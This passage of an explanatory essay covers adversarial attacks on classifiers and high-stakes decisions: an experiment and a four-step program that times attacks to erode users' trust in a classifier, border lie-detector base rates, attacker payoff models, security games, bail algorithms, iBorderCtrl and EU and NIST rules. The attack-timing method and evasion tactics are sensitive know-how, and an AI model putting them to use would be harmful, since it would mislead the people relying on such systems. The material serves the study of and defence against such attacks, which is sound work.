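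The researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs to make the classifier give a wrong answer. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others chose photographs that people were likely to feel sure about. To find these, they had earlier asked 179 people to identify birds without help, and used agreement as a sign of confidence. They left the last ten photographs unaltered, and the classifier was right about all of them.

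Participants agreed with the classifier less often on these last ten photographs when the earlier attacks had targeted birds that people felt sure about (p = 0.031). Someone who can see that a bird is a gull will notice when the classifier calls it a sparrow, but may miss a mistake about a bird she cannot identify. It made no clear difference whether the classifier's wrong answer was random or the least plausible of the nine.

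The choice of photographs explained only about 2% of the variation in how often people agreed with the classifier. The groups did not differ significantly on a stricter measure, which counts only the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the classifier's. Every group experienced attacks, so the experiment compares two ways of choosing targets and does not measure how much trust people lose compared with no attack.

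Lu and colleagues then designed a program that decides when to attack. It works as follows:

1. From the user's record of accepting and rejecting advice, estimate how much she currently trusts the classifier.
2. Predict how sure she will feel about the next case.
3. Calculate the expected gain from attacking it, including the effect on her trust in the case after that, and subtract the cost of the attack.
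4. Attack if this is better than waiting, then update the estimate of her trust when she responds.

In simulations, this program did about as well as attacking every case when the penalty for attacking was small, and about as well as never attacking when it was very large. When the penalty was moderate, the program did better than either strategy, and better than attacking at random or whenever the user was likely to feel sure. But the users were simulated, some based on the participants' behaviour and others on invented rules, so the program may do worse against real people.

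This kind of attack has to be visible to work, so the defender has a chance to catch it. Lu and colleagues suggest making the classifier especially robust on cases that people find easy, or planting decoys among those cases to detect attacks. Investigating a sudden run of obvious mistakes before giving up on the classifier would also help.

### Reviewing inputs built to fool the machine

An adversary who wants a particular wrong decision to stand needs the program to fail without the reviewer noticing, so he will prefer cases where she is unsure of her own judgment.

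The lie detection results are discouraging. When judges always saw the classifier's verdict, they accused only 13% of the writers whose statements it had classified as true. Judges without a classifier accused 19% of all writers. A liar who fools the classifier may therefore be slightly safer with a reviewer who sees its verdict than with one who has no classifier. The writers had not tailored their lies to the classifier, but a reviewer who sees only the verdict "true" cannot tell why the classifier gave it. If reviewers check only the statements that the classifier flags, they never see the lies that fool it.

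Participants in the bird experiment saw pictures built to fool the classifier, but the study measured how much they relied on it afterwards, not how often they corrected its answers on those pictures. Other experiments have tested people and machines separately on the same attacked inputs. Members of Bartoldson's team recognised most of the attacked pictures that had fooled their image classifier, so a reviewer who looked at such pictures with an open mind could correct many of the mistakes. But the team members knew about the attacks, and they did not have to review hundreds of ordinary pictures for each altered one.

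A human reviewer can help less with Kleinberg and colleagues' rewritten stories, because people could barely tell true from false even in the originals. A reviewer who rated the stories for detail would help a little, but only until the liar had a language model rewrite the story to fool people as well as the algorithm.

A reviewer who sees the program's verdict before forming her own opinion is more likely to adopt its mistakes, while one who sees it afterward is more likely to ignore it when it is right. Having her record her opinion first at least preserves a second judgment, and if the two disagree, that can prompt someone to look for more evidence.

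Human review can make a program harder to fool and still reduce its overall accuracy. Suppose a program gets 90% of ordinary cases right but fails on every attacked one, and that with a reviewer it gets 80% of ordinary cases and 60% of attacked cases right. If 50 of 1,000 cases are attacks, the program gets 855 right alone and 790 right with the reviewer. The reviewer improves overall accuracy only if more than one case in seven is an attack. But if missing an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the reviewer reduces total harm once attacks make up more than about one case in sixty.

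## How far should high-stakes decisions rely on an algorithm that people will attack?

A lie detector that does fairly well in an experiment may be of little use at a border, where few people are lying about anything serious. Suppose a detector screens 100,000 travellers, 100 of whom are lying. It flags 80% of liars and 20% of honest travellers, which is slightly better than the average text classifier in laboratory studies. It would then flag 80 liars and 19,980 honest travellers, so only about 0.4% of the people it flags would be lying.

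A flag still carries some information, because a flagged traveller is four times as likely to be lying as one picked at random. Liars can reduce that ratio by preparing.

| Hit rate | Liars flagged | Honest travellers flagged | Share of flagged people who are lying |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 80 | 19,980 | 0.40% |
| 50% | 50 | 19,980 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 20 | 19,980 | 0.10% |
| 5% | 5 | 19,980 | 0.025% |

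At a hit rate of 20%, the detector flags liars at the same rate as honest people, so the guards could do as well by stopping travellers at random. Kleinberg and colleagues' simple classifier did almost this badly after a language model had rewritten the false stories. If the hit rate falls below 20%, the detector flags honest people more often than liars, and a flag becomes evidence that a traveller is honest.

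The guards might not notice the attack. When the hit rate drops from 80% to 20%, the number of flags falls only from 20,060 to 20,000, and overall accuracy from 80% to 79.94%. Investigators would find fewer liars among the flagged travellers, but that could also mean fewer liars were travelling.

### When acting on a flag beats ignoring it

Let $p$ be the base rate, $h$ the hit rate under attack and $f$ the false alarm rate. Stopping a liar brings a benefit $B$, and stopping an honest person does harm $C$. Per traveller, stopping everyone who is flagged brings an expected benefit of $phB$ and does expected harm of $(1-p)fC$. The guards should stop flagged people if the benefit is larger. By the same reasoning, they should let the others through if stopping them would do more harm than good. The detector improves on the best decision without it only if both conditions hold:

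$$\frac{1-h}{1-f} \;<\; \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C}{B} \;<\; \frac{h}{f}$$

The guards do at least as well by stopping nobody if the right-hand condition fails, and by stopping everybody if the left-hand one fails. At the border, with a hit rate of 80%, the detector is useful if stopping a liar is worth between about 250 and 4,000 times the harm of stopping an honest traveller. At 50%, the range shrinks to between 400 and 1,600. At 20%, no value of $B$ makes the detector useful.

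The harm $C$ depends on what the guards do with a flag. A five-minute conversation with each flagged traveller would take the guards about 1,670 hours in total but do the travellers little harm. If the guards refused entry to everyone flagged, they would keep out 80 liars, but 19,980 honest people would lose their trips.

The base rate usually matters more than the quality of the test. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of a test with an AUC of 0.80 that catches half of all liars. If half the people tested are guilty, as in some criminal investigations, someone who fails has an 81% chance of being guilty. If one in 1,000 is guilty, the chance is 0.4%. The council therefore warns that a test that works adequately for criminal suspects may still be unsuitable for screening employees. It also warns that agencies may relax other precautions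 because they trust the test, and that good people may avoid jobs that require it. The formula leaves out both harms unless $C$ includes them.

### What the attacker stands to gain

The hit rate under attack depends on how many liars find it worthwhile to prepare. Suppose getting through is worth $G$ to a liar, being caught costs him a penalty $F$, and preparing costs $K$. If the detector flags prepared liars at a rate $h$ and an investigation exposes every flagged liar, he gains from a prepared attempt when

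$$(1-h)\,G - hF - K > 0$$

Let $G$ and $F$ both be 1,000 and $K$ be 100. An unprepared liar, whom the detector flags 80% of the time, can expect to lose 600, so he doesn't try. A prepared liar, whom it flags 20% of the time, can expect to gain 500. The detector therefore deters only the liars it would probably have caught. The table shows how some changes to the system would affect the prepared liar.

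| Change | Prepared liar's expected gain |
|---|---:|
| None | +500 |
| Raise the penalty from 1,000 to 4,000 | −100 |
| Audit a random 20% of travellers | +180 |
| Give everyone a second check that catches half of liars | −300 |
| Give only flagged travellers that second check, in place of the investigation | +700 |
| Allow appeals, of which liars win 20% | +580 |

Penalties work only if the authorities can prove the lie, and a flag is not proof, since almost everyone flagged is honest. If investigators could expose only half of the flagged liars, the penalty needed to deter a prepared liar would rise from 3,500 to 8,000. A heavier penalty also makes preparation more valuable to anyone who still intends to lie, and it does not deter someone who expects to die or who operates from a country that will not prosecute him.

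Random audits are useful because a liar cannot avoid them by studying the detector. If an audit always exposes a lie and the penalty is 1,000, the guards would have to audit nearly a third of all travellers to make a prepared attempt unprofitable. With a penalty of 3,000, auditing 4% would be enough. Auditing people the detector has let through also helps to measure its hit rate, but this takes many audits when lies are rare. Among 1,000 such travellers, the auditors would expect to find one liar if the hit rate had fallen to 20%, and would probably find none if it were still 80%. With 10,000 audits, the expected numbers are 10 and 2.5, which are easier to tell apart.

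*Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare inspections on public transport, explains that uniformed inspectors deter evasion by making passengers expect a check, while plain-clothes inspectors are more likely to catch evaders. An organisation that wants to know how many people are cheating would learn more from covert checks.

The second check in the table is one the liar has not prepared for, such as a call to his claimed employer. If every traveller faces it, he gets past both checks only 40% of the time. If only flagged travellers face it, it can spare many honest people, but most prepared liars never face it.

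Appeals also mainly protect honest people. If honest travellers win 90% of their appeals and liars win 20%, the number of honest people stopped falls from 19,980 to 1,998, and the number of unprepared liars stopped falls from 80 to 64. Ignoring the cost of the appeals, stopping a liar then has to be worth only about 31 times the harm of stopping an honest person, instead of 250 times. But appeals give liars a second chance, and a detailed explanation of each decision could teach them how the detector works.

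Limiting attempts makes it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error. Someone with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Lowd and Meek's procedure for getting past a spam filter, which took about 25,000 queries, would take more than 2,000 years at one query a month. An attacker can evade such limits with false identities, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did, or by practising on a similar system of his own. Some attackers need no practice, as Pfründer and colleagues' experiment showed.

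### Patrols drawn at random

Security agencies have used randomised schedules designed for adversaries who watch them. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes ARMOR, which began scheduling police patrols at Los Angeles airport in 2007. Later systems scheduled air marshals on American flights and Coast Guard patrols protecting ferries. The designers assume that an attacker can learn how often each target is protected, but not where the patrols will be on a given day, and will choose the target with the highest expected payoff. The program looks for the probabilities of protecting each target that leave the defender best off after that choice.

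In this model, a *Stackelberg security game*, the two sides can value targets differently. Suppose one patrol has to cover two terminals, and an attack succeeds only at the unpatrolled one. If an attack on terminal A succeeds, the defender loses 10 and the attacker gains 2. At terminal B, the defender loses 2 and the attacker gains 4. If the patrol covers A 35% of the time, the attacker expects to gain 1.3 from A and 1.4 from B, so he attacks B, and the defender's expected loss is 0.7. A minimax defender, who prepares for the most harmful choice, would cover A five times out of six and expect to lose 1.67.

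Modelling the attacker more than halves the loss here, but only if the defender estimates his preferences correctly. If he cares more about A than the defender thinks, the 35% schedule loses 6.5, while the minimax schedule still loses 1.67. At Los Angeles airport, the designers took these values from safety experts, who based them on the number of lives at risk. Outsiders cannot easily check such choices. *GUARD* (2025) notes that the values used in real security games remain largely unavailable to researchers.

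Evaluation is also hard because attacks on airports are rare and, as Tambe (2012) points out in *Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security*, adversaries cannot be relied on to cooperate. Perrault and colleagues report that police seized more guns and drugs at the airport after ARMOR's introduction and used the system for ten years. This is weak evidence, since other things may have changed at the same time. The US Transportation Security Administration evaluated the air marshal system independently and found it useful.

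The best test took place on the Los Angeles metro, where fare evasion is common enough to measure. In *Security Games in the Field*, Delle Fave, Brown and colleagues (2014) sent two officers along a line of 22 stations for up to two hours on each of 21 weekdays. The officers followed a schedule from the game-theoretic program on 11 days and a uniformly random schedule on the other ten. They could change the random schedule based on what they knew was happening on the line. They caught an average of 15.52 evaders per half hour with the program's schedule and 9.55 with the random one, a statistically significant difference.

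Both schedules were random, so the experiment suggests that randomising alone is not enough and that the probabilities matter. It also tested whether officers could use the program in practice. In an earlier trial, late trains and medical emergencies had kept interrupting the planned patrols, so the researchers redesigned the system to update the schedule after each disruption.

However, the number of captures is an ambiguous measure, because a patrol that deterred every evader would catch nobody. Evaders also had little time to study the new schedules, so the trial is better evidence of how the schedules perform against passengers' existing habits than of how well they resist evaders who adapt.

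Delle Fave and colleagues also ran an eight-hour counter-terrorism exercise with 80 officers. On 11 of 12 questions, observers rated security higher under the program's schedule than under one drawn up by people. The human schedule always came first, though, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Nobody tried to get past the patrols, either.

### Relying on the algorithm where it beats people

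One position is that an organisation should use an algorithm wherever it makes fewer harmful mistakes than the people who would otherwise decide. The best argument for this is that rejecting a flawed algorithm leaves the decision with someone who may be worse. People can be fooled too, and without help, they detect lies barely better than chance.

Bail hearings provide some of the most detailed evidence from real decisions. American judges have to decide whether to release defendants before trial, and algorithms can estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear in court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research in *Man and Machine*. A 2018 study by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg (not the Kleinberg who studies lie detection) and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%.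 In simulations, following their algorithm could have reduced crime, mainly failures to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

Such comparisons are difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues made use of courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. Lenient judges released some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behaviour of those defendants helps to show what the jailed ones would have done. The researchers had to try different assumptions about defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed.

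In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, those judges seemed to make better use of details such as aggravating circumstances. The other judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicts little about misconduct. The sample contained only 62 judges, so this explanation is tentative.

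Other bail studies are less favourable to algorithms. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system used in many American courts, made more mistakes than judges and was unnecessarily harsh. They also analysed the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the system's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it. Whether an algorithm beats judges therefore depends on the algorithm, and even a better one may change little if judges keep the final say.

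The main objection is that an algorithm that wins this comparison on ordinary cases can still lose it under attack. The bail results don't answer this objection, because the bail algorithms mostly use age, charges and criminal record, which a defendant can hardly change before a hearing, while a lie detector relies on words that a liar is free to choose. The results therefore support relying on algorithms whose inputs are hard to fake more than they support relying on algorithms in general.

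Algorithms also tend to fail in the same way everywhere. A story that fools one border guard may not fool the next, but a story that fools a program will probably work at every crossing that uses the same version, so a liar can reuse it and sell it to others.

### Requiring a test under attack

A second position is that nobody should rely on an algorithm for a high-stakes decision until testers have measured how it performs against capable adversaries. The best argument for this is that ordinary test results can be very misleading, as they were for KataGo and undefended image classifiers. Users will eventually face people who want the algorithm to fail, so a test without such people doesn't match the conditions of use.

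The objection is that nobody can measure true worst-case performance for most systems, so a strict requirement might exclude every algorithm, including those that would do better than the present arrangements. The people the algorithm would replace have not passed such a test either.

A more workable requirement would set limits on the attacker's resources and compare the algorithm with people under the same attack. For the border detector, testers could give volunteers a week, a language model and payment for each lie that gets through, then test them against both the detector and experienced interviewers. The resulting hit rates would replace the laboratory figures in the formula above. These rates would be upper limits, since a richer or more patient attacker might do better. The operator should therefore leave a margin for error and repeat the test as attackers improve.

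### Barring some uses

A third position is that some uses are unacceptable however well the algorithm performs on ordinary cases. This position is strongest where lies are rare, the cues are weak and a false alarm does serious harm. No threshold can then catch most liars without accusing many honest people. The National Research Council reached a similar view of polygraphs, advising the US government not to rely on them to screen current or prospective employees for spies, according to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002).

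Opponents of such bans can argue that a poor detector may deter people who believe it works. The council acknowledges that a polygraph programme might deter some spies even if the threshold is so lenient that almost nobody fails, particularly if the threshold is uncertain. But a prepared spy has less to fear, and the agency may trust him more after he passes. A ban could also prevent people from developing something better, although it could allow research that affects no real decisions.

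The European Union's iBorderCtrl project raised these issues in practice by testing lie-detecting avatars that questioned travellers at borders. It cost €4.5 million and ended in 2019, according to The Star's *EU’s lie-detecting virtual border guards face court scrutiny* (2021). Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament and a critic of the project, sued in March 2019 for the release of documents about its legality and ethics.

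In December 2021, the EU's General Court granted access to parts of the documents that discussed the reliability, ethics and legality of such technology in general. According to Patrick Breyer, it let the authorities withhold information about the particular system, including its false positives and the risk of discrimination, to protect commercial interests. Breyer appealed, and De Bandt's *Breyer Case* records that the Court of Justice ruled on 7 September 2023. He lost, according to Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret in lie detector biometrics*, though his lawsuit had already led to the release of many documents, some of them redacted.

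The judgments concerned access to documents and did not decide whether border lie detectors are lawful. They left the public without the figures needed for a calculation like the one at the start of this section. Security is a good reason to hide a detector's weights, but publishing its hit rate and false alarm rate would help a liar very little. In EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments*, the migration lawyer Petra Molnar responds to the 2021 judgment by calling for stricter governance of such experiments.

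### What the law and official guidance require

The EU's AI Act classes AI polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk where other laws permit police, migration or border authorities to use them. It does not ban lie detectors at borders, but it does ban most systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, which could cover a lie detector that reads employees' faces.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The systems must also be protected, where appropriate, against attacks such as tampering with training data and inputs designed to make the model err. This is close to the position that an algorithm should be shown to work under attack before people rely on it, but "appropriate" leaves open how strong the attacker should be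 and how often the system may fail.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act, which the National Law Review identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists migration among the affected fields and gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk AI built into regulated products. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act, the chapter that contains Article 15. Some systems already on the market will also get a grace period.

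In the United States, NIST offers voluntary guidance on adversarial machine learning, most recently in a report from March 2025. For systems that classify or predict, the report covers *evasion* (altering the input), *poisoning* (corrupting the training data) and attacks on privacy. For generative AI, according to the OECD's summary, it also covers attacks on the supply chain, misuse, the security of AI agents and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads. For each kind of attack, the report describes possible defences and their limits. It can help an organisation decide which attacks to test, but it does not set a hit rate that a detector must maintain under attack.
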